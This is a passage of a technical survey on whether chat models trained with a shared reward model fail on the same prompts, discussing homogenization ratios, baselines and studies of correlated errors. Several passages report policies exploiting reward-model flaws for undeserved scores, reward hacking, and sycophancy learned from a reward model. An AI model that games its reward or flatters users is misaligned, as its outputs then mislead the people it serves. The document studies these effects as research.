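A policy learns from the answers it samples, so a base model that never gives the flawed answer never receives the undeserved reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a simplified policy with a single prompt. Even if training could take every possible answer into account, wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable answers would hardly change the outcome of training, because each answer's influence on the update is proportional to its current probability. The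 guarantee weakens quickly in long runs, because the maximum initial probability for which it holds shrinks exponentially with training time.

The same analysis shows that an answer usually gains probability only if it scores above the policy's current average. An overscored answer might therefore become more likely in a weak model, whose typical answers score lower, and less likely in a strong one. Shang and colleagues also identify errors that help. A policy that is much more likely to give a mediocre answer than an excellent one can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score helps the policy avoid this. The same reward model error could therefore harm one chat model and benefit another.

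Training speed also differs between policies. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers a policy is likely to produce. The same reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers but nearly equal scores to another's, so two models trained with it for the same number of steps may pick up very different amounts of its error.

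A chat model can avoid learning a reward model's flaw if its training prompts never call for the flawed kind of answer, since that answer is then never rewarded. This protection is incomplete, because habits learned on some prompts can spread to others. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), several models were trained on mathematics questions with a signal that failed to separate an answer's correctness from its position. Some of them then chose option A more often than control models did on questions about biology, management and other subjects. The faulty signal was not a learned reward model, but the experiment shows that one fault can spread beyond the training prompts in several models.

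If the shared reward model supplies half of the total reward and the other half is unaffected by the flaw, the 2-point error shrinks to 1 point and the factor falls from 54.6 to 7.4. A second reward that penalizes the flaw could cancel the error. Rewards checked by a program can do this for wrong answers to math problems, but not for flattering or long-winded replies to open questions.

**Later training.** Developers can try to train the flaw away afterwards, each using different data, but this may be difficult. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy couldn't recover from overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its answers had become less varied, which left reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to reward. Starting each round from a blend of older and newer weights worked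 better, but the worst-affected runs still didn't recover. Returning to the original model each round was the most reliable approach. The models were very small, and the later rounds used only more reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on well-written demonstrations might work better.

### Experiments with several base models

The direct test would be to train several base models with one reward model, then the same base models with another, and compare their mistakes prompt by prompt. No such study seems to have been published. Three studies come close because they train policies from different families with the same reward model, but they report only averages.

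Razin and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with each of four public reward models and used ArmoRM as the measure of true quality. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score of the four, but its scores for each policy's answers were the most spread out. Every policy's training reward rose most with RM-Gemma-2B, without a matching rise in true quality. This looks like one reward model's errors affecting several policies at once. However, the reward model that gave the best results was not the same for every policy, so the base model also affects how much a policy gains from a given reward model.

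Shang and colleagues extended this to 13 reward models and four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. A reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how much a policy would improve, with correlations below 0.4 and sometimes negative. They too measured improvement mainly with ArmoRM. Both studies therefore counted responses that ArmoRM wrongly rewarded as improvements, so neither could have detected a fault that ArmoRM shared with the reward models under test.

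*BiasReducer* (2026), which describes a method for editing a reward model to reduce its biases, provides the clearest evidence of transmission. The experiment trained two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each with either the original or the edited version of one Mistral-7B reward model. The edited version reduced verbosity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) without lowering answer quality, both in training and in best-of-*n*. Since only the reward model changed, at least part of the verbosity and sycophancy must have come from it. The concern about monoculture is that models will fail on the same prompts, and the reported results don't show whether the two policies were sycophantic on the same ones.

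Averages can also hide differences in how policies exploit a reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies become tuned to the reward model they train with. This suggests that two policies trained with the same reward model should learn similar mistakes, but they may still find different ways to get the same undeserved scores.

The same algebra could be used to test for a shared reward model's influence without first deciding which answers are bad. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) solves the formula for the optimal policy for the reward, and treats the result, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, as the reward that a policy is aligned with. A researcher could take a fixed set of answers to each prompt and calculate how much training changed the log-probability of each answer in two chat models. If both models had been trained to the optimum for the same reward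 model, the changes on each prompt would lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. In real training runs the points would scatter, and less scatter would indicate that more of the reward model's shared influence had survived differences in base model, training prompts and stopping time. The test requires each model's weights from before and after this stage of training, which some developers of open models publish.

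## Measuring whether chat models fail on the same prompts

Evaluators can test whether chat models fail on the same prompts by giving several models one set of prompts and applying a rule for which answers are bad. They then count the prompts that every model answers badly and compare that count with the number expected if the models failed independently. Bommasani and colleagues designed this comparison for people assessed by several algorithms, such as job applicants, but it applies to prompts with little change.

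### The homogenization ratio

Let $F_{ij}$ be 1 if chat model $j$ answers prompt $i$ badly, and 0 if it answers well. With $N$ prompts and $k$ models, the failure rate of model $j$ is

$$f_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_{ij}$$

A prompt is a systemic failure if $F_{ij} = 1$ for every model. The homogenization ratio divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent failures would produce:

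$$H = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} F_{i1}F_{i2}\cdots F_{ik}}{f_1 f_2 \cdots f_k}$$

The product in the numerator is 1 only when all the models fail on a prompt, so the numerator is the share of prompts on which they all fail. A ratio of 1 means the models fail together as often as they would if their failures were independent, and a ratio above 1 means they fail together more often.

Suppose three chat models each fail 10% of 1,000 prompts. If they fail independently, all three should fail on $0.1^3 \times 1{,}000 = 1$ prompt. If evaluators find 40 such prompts, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 40. The ratio would be 100 if the models failed on exactly the same 100 prompts, and 0 if all three never failed on the same prompt. Each model would score 90% regardless, so ordinary benchmark scores can't distinguish these cases.

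Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate of shared failure by the rate expected by chance, because inaccurate models share more failures even if they fail independently. This correction is incomplete, since the highest possible ratio also depends on the failure rates. Three models that each fail half of the prompts can't have a ratio above 4, even if they fail on identical prompts. When failures are rare, one prompt can change the ratio greatly. Five models that each fail 5% of 1,000 prompts would share about 0.0003 failures by chance, so a single shared failure gives a ratio of 3,200. In one experiment, Bommasani and colleagues dropped two of four tasks because the models made so few errors on them that no one experienced a failure on all four.

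They suggest another measure for products that people can choose between, such as voice assistants. It divides the average loss when each person gets the model that serves them best by the average loss of the best single model. If a bad answer has a loss of 1 and a good answer 0, the three chat models in the example score 0.04/0.10, or 0.4. A user who tried all three on every prompt would still get no good answer to 40% of the prompts that any given model fails. If the models failed independently, the figure would be 1%. This measure seems more natural for chat models, at least for users who can easily switch.

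In one respect, shared failure is easier to measure among chat models than among employers. Auditors of hiring have to match applicants across firms, which privacy rules may prevent, while anyone can send the same prompt to every open chat model. But a model may answer that prompt well once and badly the next time, so evaluators should sample several answers from each model and estimate how often it fails.

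Measuring shared failures also requires a trustworthy judge of the answers. If the judge has the same fault as the reward model used in training, it will accept the flawed answers and miss the systemic failures. Some prompts have no wrong answer. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) distinguishes models that are wrong in the same way from models that make the same choice on such prompts. The homogenization ratio applies only to shared errors.

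### Experiments with shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test the component-sharing hypothesis, starting with shared training data. They needed records from which models could predict several things about the same person:

- From 1,000 German credit contracts, models predicted whether a loan was good or bad and whether the amount exceeded 2,000.
- From US Census survey records on 3.6 million people, they predicted employment, health insurance, and income relative to the poverty line.
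- From records on 21,790 American law students, they predicted who would pass the bar exam and who would get above-average grades.

The researchers trained one model for each task under two conditions. In the fixed condition, all the models learned from the same sample of people. In the disjoint condition, each model learned from a separate sample of the same size, drawn at random from the same source. They repeated this with four kinds of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

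The fixed condition generally produced a higher homogenization ratio, while error rates in the two conditions were nearly identical. In some exceptions, the disjoint models had the higher ratio. Bommasani and colleagues warn that counts of systemic failure are unstable even in such a controlled setting. On the census data, the effect was clearest with small training sets. This makes sense because two large random samples from one population contain mostly the same information.

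The contrast between the conditions was also mild, because even the disjoint models learned from the same population, with labels collected in the same way. Developers who hire different raters and give them different instructions would probably end up with less similar data.

The second set of experiments tested shared foundation models, and the results were less favourable to the hypothesis. The image tasks were to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The researchers adapted CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of images and text, either by linear probing, which trains only a simple classifier on top of CLIP's unchanged weights, or by fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. They also trained models with the same architecture from scratch, using only the celebrity photographs.

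The models trained from scratch had the highest ratio, followed by the probed models and then the fine-tuned ones. If shared weights caused shared failures, the probed models should have had the highest ratio and those trained from scratch the lowest. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch had all learned the peculiarities of the celebrity dataset, and that CLIP's much broader training kept the others from doing so.

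In the language experiments, they adapted RoBERTa to four text-classification tasks. The texts came from different people, so the researchers could compare failures only by group, based on whether a text used male terms, female terms or neither. Probing again gave a higher ratio than fine-tuning. A third method, BitFit, changes only the model's bias parameters, so models adapted this way share 99.92% of their weights. But their ratio was about the same as after full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, so the number of shared weights seems a poor guide to how often models fail together.

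A reward checkpoint used in training supplies judgements about answers, much as labelled data does, and passes no weights to the chat model. The data-sharing experiments are therefore the closer analogy, and their results were also more consistent. But they used small classifiers that made yes-or-no predictions from tables, and the models in each set performed different tasks. The experiments support the predicted direction of the effect for reward models but give almost no idea of its size.

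### Shared failures in deployed systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, analyzed an existing audit of commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu. The audit covered three tasks (recognizing emotions in faces, recognizing spoken commands, and classifying the sentiment of a text), with three competing services for each task and eleven datasets in all. On every dataset, all three services failed together, and all three succeeded together, more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

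The failure rates that Toups and colleagues published are enough to calculate both measures above. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Dataset and task | Failure rates of the three services | Failed by all three | Homogenization ratio | Share of the best service's failures common to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB, emotions | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 15.2% | 4.0 | 54% |
| DIGIT, speech | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
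| FLUENT, speech | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | about 260 | 53% |
| WAIMAI, sentiment | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |
| IMDB, sentiment | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 | 32% |

The ratio for FLUENT is about 65 times the ratio for RAFDB, but in both datasets, a person failed by the best service had almost the same chance of also being failed by the other two. The difference between the ratios comes almost entirely from the difference in accuracy. Someone who compares sets of chat models by the ratio alone could wrongly conclude that accurate models are far more alike than inaccurate ones.

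The audit followed the services from 2020 to 2022, so Toups and colleagues could check on which inputs the services improved. They looked at every time a service gained at least half a percentage point of accuracy in a year. On average, 27% of the errors the service could have corrected were systemic failures, meaning inputs that both rivals also failed, but only 10% of its improvement came from those inputs. Amazon's sentiment service, for example, reduced its error rate on WAIMAI by 2.5 points, but the number of systemic failures didn't change because it corrected 78 and created 78 new ones.

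If chat models follow the same pattern, a developer's next release will mostly fix failures on prompts that other models already handle. Average scores could then rise for years while the set of prompts that every model fails hardly changes.

None of this shows that shared components caused the failures. Toups and colleagues expected them to be part of the explanation, but couldn't test this because the companies disclose little about how they build their services. The same study also found correlated errors among people. On 656 images of skin lesions, the errors of two board-certified dermatologists coincided even more than those of two dermatology models.

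### The choice of baseline

The homogenization ratio assumes that independent models are equally likely to fail together on any prompt. But some prompts are harder than others, and this alone raises the ratio. Suppose 20% of prompts are hard and each model fails 42% of them, while the other 80% are easy and each model fails 2% of those. Each model's overall failure rate is still 10%:

$$0.2 \times 0.42 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.10$$

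Now let three models fail independently within each kind of prompt. The share of prompts that all three fail is

$$0.2 \times 0.42^3 + 0.8 \times 0.02^3 \approx 0.0148$$

This is about 15 prompts in 1,000, or a ratio of about 15, even though the models have nothing in common except that the same prompts are hard for them. If evaluators use this as the baseline, the 40 shared failures in the earlier example are 2.7 times the expected number instead of 40 times.

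The numbers are not extreme by the standards of the commercial services. To fit a model of this kind to their data, Toups and colleagues had to assume that 20% to 30% of cases were hard and that failure rates on those cases were two to five times the overall rate, values they considered "quite extreme". They also checked whether people found the same cases hard. In one set of face images labelled by ten people, systemic failures were more common where the labellers disagreed, but they also occurred on images where nearly everyone agreed. Among the skin lesions that both dermatologists diagnosed correctly, the two models failed together about as often as they would if their failures were independent. Difficulty for humans therefore seems to explain some but not all of the shared failure.

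Toups and colleagues nevertheless kept simple independence as their baseline. They argue that difficulty depends on who attempts the task, and that several systems may find a case hard because their developers used similar data or methods. Correcting for difficulty could therefore remove the effect researchers want to measure. They add that a person whom every system fails is no better off if the case was hard.

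Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much depends on this choice. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its basic form, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $a_i$ measures how strongly ability affects success on the question, and $d_i$ is higher for easier questions. The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ turns the sum into a probability. Jo and his colleagues subtracted this probability from the actual result, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and checked whether the differences were correlated between models.

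Jo and colleagues applied this to exam results for two sets of language models, one of 72 and the other of 451. With the difficulty term fixed at zero, the models appeared strongly correlated, as earlier studies had found. When the researchers let difficulty vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That does not settle the matter in favour of difficulty, because the estimates of difficulty come from the same models whose similarity is in question. In another experiment, they trained 57 classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, of which 40 were random forests (a method that combines many decision trees). When they analysed the random forests alone, they found almost no excess correlation, because their analysis treated any case that random forests tend to get wrong as a hard case. The similarity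 among the random forests became visible when they added neural networks and logistic regressions, which succeeded on some of those cases.

If evaluators estimate prompt difficulty only from chat models trained with the same reward model checkpoint, prompts on which that checkpoint misled all the models will look inherently hard. To avoid this, evaluators should include models trained in other ways.

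Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently detailed baseline can account for any pattern of shared failure. With three models, for example, one can sort prompts into eight types according to which models fail them. Each model then either fails every prompt of a given type or passes every one, so no correlation remains within a type. Such a baseline doesn't explain why models fail together, but because it always fits, the data alone aren't enough to determine which baseline is right. They recommend deciding in advance, on theoretical grounds, which kinds of agreement the baseline should account for, and then repeating the analysis with several reasonable baselines.

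The direct test from the previous section, which trains the same base models with different reward models, would avoid most of this difficulty. Researchers could copy the fixed and disjoint conditions by training three base models with one reward-model checkpoint, then training fresh copies with a different checkpoint each. Suppose the individual failure rates were similar, but all three models failed on 40 prompts in the first condition and 15 in the second. Sharing the checkpoint would then account for about 25 of the 40 shared failures, and the researchers would not have to decide which prompts were hard. They would need to repeat the first condition with each checkpoint as the shared one, in case one of them was unusually bad.

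### Limited jobs and unlimited answers

Even if sharing a reward model makes chat models fail together, it might not make anyone worse off. Hedden and Raghavan argue this about hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people are left jobless under monoculture or polyculture. They find objections to monoculture about information and exploration more persuasive.

Firms that rank applicants identically still can't all hire the same person. Once the first firm hires the top candidate, the runner-up becomes the next firm's top choice.

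Hedden and Raghavan consider one exception, in which each firm hires every applicant who scores above a fixed threshold. Applicants then have a better chance of finding a job if the firms use different algorithms, because they need to pass only one of several tests. Hedden and Raghavan dismiss this case for hiring because it assumes that polyculture creates extra jobs, which they see no reason to expect.

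Chat models have no fixed number of good answers to give out, so one prompt can get a good answer without another losing one. If three models each fail 10% of 1,000 prompts and always fail together, 100 prompts get no good answer from any of them. If the models fail independently, only 1 does, and the other 99 get a good answer from at least one model.

A similar reversal applies to their argument about social groups. Depending on what one assumes about the algorithms, monoculture can make the exclusion of a whole group more likely, less likely or equally likely. With 100 candidates and 90 firms that have one job each, 90 algorithms are less likely to share a bias against a group than one algorithm is to have it. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that candidates can also miss out without bias. A candidate whom every firm ranks second will be jobless if each firm's first choice is a different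 person.

Chat models have no equivalent of the job candidate who always comes second. A prompt is a systemic failure only if every model fails it, which can't be more likely than a given model failing it. So the reasoning that Hedden and Raghavan reject for hiring is sound for chat models if the shared reward model is no better than the ones it replaces.

Suppose three chat models trained with separate reward models would each fail on 20% of prompts, independently of one another, while training them with a better, shared reward model would reduce this to 10% but make them all fail on the same prompts. Sharing would halve the failure rate for someone who uses only one model, but for someone who tries all three, the share of prompts with no good answer would rise from 0.8% to 10%. The harm from monoculture therefore depends partly on how many users would try another model.

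Competition might limit the harm, as Hedden and Raghavan expect in their film-awards example. If all the ceremonies gave the same result, people would watch only the first, so later juries would have a reason to use the shared ranking differently. Chat-model developers have a similar incentive, since a model that handles prompts its rivals fail on could attract those rivals' users.

The commercial services that Toups and colleagues studied give some reason to doubt that this is enough. These services were also competing, yet they mostly improved on cases that their rivals already handled. Nobody knows whether the companies tried to find the shared failures, and developers can query open chat models much more easily than an employer can learn whom its competitors rejected. But a developer who measures progress by average accuracy has little reason to look for shared failures, because average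 accuracy weights a prompt that every rival fails the same as any other.

Agreement between film-award juries is also easier to justify than shared failure between chat models. If one actor really was the best, perhaps every jury should choose that actor, but no similar argument justifies every model giving the same user a bad answer.

Hedden and Raghavan mention that bias can be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. This advantage of monoculture partly applies to shared reward models. Auditors could examine one widely used reward checkpoint instead of dozens, but correcting it would help only future chat models. Developers would have to retrain the existing ones, whereas employers who rely on a vendor's screening tool can get a correction as soon as the vendor updates it.

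The harm is also usually smaller than in hiring. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that a just society must let people relate to one another as equals. On this view, losing one opportunity is generally not a serious harm, but being shut out of all employment, education or credit is. A user who gets a bad answer from every chat model can often rephrase the question, search the web or ask a person. The harm would be closest to that of being shut out of all employment for someone who depends on chat models for something important, such as medical or legal information, and has no good alternative.

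### Who would bear the shared failures

Shared failures can mostly affect one group without changing average accuracy much. Suppose a reward model underrates answers that suit speakers of a particular dialect. It might give low scores to replies written in the dialect, even when the user asked for one, or fail to penalize answers that misinterpret a dialect expression. This example and the numbers that follow are hypothetical.

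Suppose 20 of the 1,000 prompts are in the dialect, and all 20 are among the 40 that every model fails. Dialect speakers then get no good answer from any of the three models, so switching doesn't help them. For everyone else, only 20 of 980 prompts, or about 2%, fail on all three models. Each model can still have an overall failure rate of 10%.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* describes one way models could all fail the same group without any prejudice in the data. If a group appears in a fraction $p$ of examples, a random sample of $n$ examples will contain none from that group with probability $(1-p)^n$. Every model trained on a sample without the group may fail it, because nothing in the data sets the group apart. Retraining on the same sample with a different random seed can't supply the missing information.

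Suppose 1 in 100,000 preference pairs involves the dialect. A dataset of 80,000 pairs, about the size of the Skywork set described earlier, has a 45% chance of containing none. If three developers use a reward model trained on that dataset, the chance that all three miss the dialect is also 45%. If each developer collected a separate set of 80,000 pairs, that chance would fall to 9%. A single publisher who collected 240,000 pairs would have the same 9% chance of missing it, so the benefit here comes from having more data, not several reward models. A reward model might also judge dialect answers well without any in its preference data, since its base model may have learned the dialect in pretraining.

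The dermatology study provides evidence that models can share failures unevenly across groups, though in a very different setting. Toups and colleagues compared the two diagnostic models' joint failure rate with the independence baseline for each of three ranges of skin tone. The rate was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline for the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. The two dermatologists' joint failures did not differ significantly by skin tone.

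In other settings, the people whom every model fails may have nothing obvious in common. On the census data, Bommasani and colleagues found much more homogenization among individuals than among racial groups, for which the ratio stayed close to 1. Comparing average failure rates by race would have missed most of the shared failures. Evaluators of chat models could miss shared failures in the same way if they publish average scores for each language or dialect but not the results for each prompt.

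## Evidence of shared failure among released language models

Researchers have found many similarities among chat models from different companies. Some models reject the same job applicants, and many choose the same wrong answers in exams. A shared reward model is one of several possible causes, but none of these studies was designed to isolate its effect, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

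### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

The most informative evidence comes from simulated hiring, because *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from ten developers both before and after post-training. Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into a chat model, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continuing with DPO or reinforcement learning.

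Each prompt described a job vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to pick one to interview. The researchers generated the vacancies and profiles from data on real job adverts and careers in 76 occupations, most of which require a degree. They then changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a race, a gender and an age, which gave eight versions of each prompt. Every model was given each version 20 times, with the altered applicant listed first in half the trials. Each model made 121,600 choices. The callback rate is the share of the 20 trials in which the model picked the altered applicant.

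Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models had a callback rate below 50%. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained models 17.3%. If each model had rejected half of the applicants independently of the others, the figure would have been

$$\frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1024} \approx 1.1\%$$

The base models excluded about 5 times as many people as this simple baseline predicts, and the post-trained models excluded about 16 times as many. The baseline doesn't account for some applicants being better suited to the job than others.

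The researchers split the agreement between models into two parts. They measured the first, residual correlation, by averaging each applicant's callback rate over the eight demographic versions and comparing these averages between models. They measured the second, bias correlation, by comparing how far the callback rate moved when only the demographic details changed. Post-training raised the average residual correlation between two models by 0.377 and the average bias correlation by 0.092, so most of the new agreement concerned something other than demographics, probably the applicants' qualifications. Measures of how well the applicants matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates for base models and 16.5% for post-trained ones.

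Some of the increase in exclusion may only reflect how poorly the base models did the task. A model that always picked the applicant listed first would have a callback rate of exactly 50% for everyone, so it would never count as rejecting anybody. Whether an applicant's skills fitted the job had almost no effect on the choices of the base versions of Granite 4 and Moonlight. Exclusion also depends heavily on the question format. When the researchers instead asked for a rating of one applicant from 1 to 10, exclusion rates rose from under 1% in every demographic group to between 47% and 55%.

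The effect of age looks more like a shared error, since the researchers changed only the graduation year. Post-training lowered the callback rate of older applicants by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones. Eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. IBM's Granite 4 moved furthest, from no age effect to a penalty of 10 points, while Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5 moved slightly the other way. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Post-training had no such consistent effect for race or gender, where one or two unusual models accounted for much of the average change.

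To find out where the age bias came from, Bone and colleagues tested Olmo, whose developer, AllenAI, publishes the weights from each stage of post-training.

| Olmo checkpoint | Effect of being older on the callback rate | Weight on matching skills |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −5.1 points | 1.30 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −10.1 points | 1.94 |
| After DPO | −9.4 points | 2.27 |
| After reinforcement learning | −9.3 points | 2.38 |

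Olmo's age penalty doubled during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. Optimization against a reward model can't have caused the increase, because it would have come later. A reward model could still have contributed if the developers used one to choose the fine-tuning examples, as the SmolLM2 developers did with ArmoRM, but there is no sign of this in the Olmo results. Olmo's last stage used automatically checked rewards, so these checkpoints can't show what reinforcement learning with a preference reward model would have done.

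The weight on matching skills changed differently, with about 59% of its total increase coming during supervised fine-tuning, 31% during DPO and 10% during the final stage. If attention to skills explains why the ten models agree, and if the other developers' training worked similarly, preference optimization might account for roughly a third of the additional agreement, though this is a guess from a single model. Even that third would be evidence of monoculture only if the developers had used the same reward model or judge. This looks unlikely for at least one of them, since NVIDIA trained its own generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano.

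### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied wrong answers on a much larger scale. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, Stanford's leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

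On HELM, where every question has three wrong options, pairs of models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

Random picking is a low baseline, though. Exam writers try to make the wrong options tempting, and one is usually more tempting than the others. If 60% of wrong answers to a question fall on one option and 20% on each of the other two, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 44\%$ of the time when both are wrong. Mistakes in the answer key can also raise agreement, because the good models may all give the true answer and be marked wrong.

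Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and two with the same base architecture agreed about 8 points more often. A typical pair with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time, so shared companies and architectures explain little of the gap between 13% and 42%.

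Pairs of more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The HELM regression predicts that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, will give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss, compared with 60% for an average pair. This may be partly because accurate models get only the hardest or most misleading questions wrong. The regressions explained between 34% and 61% of the variation between pairs, so much of it may come from causes that Kim and colleagues did not measure.

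Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. The two models are probably connected more closely than by a shared reward model, which would change the odds of each answer by the same factor in both models but leave the differences between their base models.

These errors also have practical consequences. In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its randomly chosen model ranked highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable.

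Whether a chat model gets a fact right probably depends mostly on pretraining, while preference training has more effect on how it answers questions without an answer key. Exam questions are therefore not the best place to look for a reward model's influence.

### Trading and forecasting

Two 2026 studies tested models on decisions under uncertainty rather than exams. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left across models.

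These leftover parts were more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models, whether capability was measured by exam scores or by ratings from people who compared the models' answers. Having the same provider made no significant difference to the correlation. Because of the correlation, averaging any number of the models would have reduced the variance of the leftover part by at most about half, from 0.021 to 0.010.

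The result is less solid than it looks. The 21 pairs are not independent observations, because they come from seven models that each appear in six pairs. The leftover part of a trade also isn't necessarily a mistake, because the scenarios also varied in price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, and good models might all respond to these in the same sensible way.

Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With neutral commentary, the models kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. When there were no random traders and every copy read commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. This shows how much harm a shared false belief can do, but it doesn't help explain why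 different models agree, because each market contained only one model.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This measure exaggerates their similarity because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. If one forecaster always said 30% and another always said 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated.

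Spiro also offers a little evidence about what causes these biases. For questions resolved before the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasters and the models tended to be most biased on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87, so the models may have learned their biases from human writing during pretraining. But the comparison covers only five topics, and for questions resolved after the launch the correlation was slightly negative.

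Most of the models in these two studies are proprietary, and the companies behind them presumably use their own reward models. If so, chat models can become this similar without sharing a reward checkpoint.

### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

The suspicion that preference training makes models more uniform predates most of this work. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, by Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, described how a model's output can be less varied than the data it learned from. For example, the code a model writes varies less than the code in its training set. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, the narrowing was worse in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and changing the prompts and sampling settings did not eliminate it.

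That research was about the answers of one model. Two developers who used different reward models could narrow their chat models toward different answers, and users would still find variety by switching between them. If a shared reward model causes the narrowing, the two chat models should converge on the same answers.

Different models give very similar answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times and measured how close the answers were in meaning. Randomly paired answers usually score between 0.1 and 0.2 on the scale they used, but answers to the same prompt from two different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When the prompt asked for a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average. They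 would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

A river is a good metaphor for time, so this is evidence of shared choices, not shared failure. The overlap still matters to someone who consults several models for new ideas.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how reward models score answers that people consider equally good. For 50 of the prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, and the researchers compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores matched the human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them. Some of the drop for answers of similar quality is unavoidable, because any two sets of scores correlate less well when the items hardly differ.

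The result suggests how a reward model could make chat models uniform. If people like two answers equally but the reward model scores one half a point higher, training with a β of 0.5 multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by about 2.7 in every chat model that uses the reward model. Chat models trained with different reward models would favour the same answer only if those reward models happened to have the same arbitrary preferences. Comparing reward models with people can't establish whether they do.

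Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked into whether models that write alike also fail together. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to the same kind of open-ended prompts, and measured the difference between two answers by how well they compress together:

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

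Here $C(x)$ is the length of answer $x$ after compression, and $xy$ is the two answers joined together. If the answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 750 bytes together, the distance is $(750 - 400)/500 = 0.7$. If the second answer repeats the first, the two together compress to about the same size as one, and the distance is close to 0. The researchers then scrambled the order of the characters and measured the distance again to estimate how much of it depends only on which characters the answers contain. They removed that part and call the remainder inferred generative-process diversity.

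A separate measurement of shared failure used ten sets of questions with known answers. Its baseline for each pair of models accounted for how often the two erred and how strongly each question's wrong options attracted the other 36 models. Tempting wrong options are therefore much less of a problem here than in the comparison with random picking.

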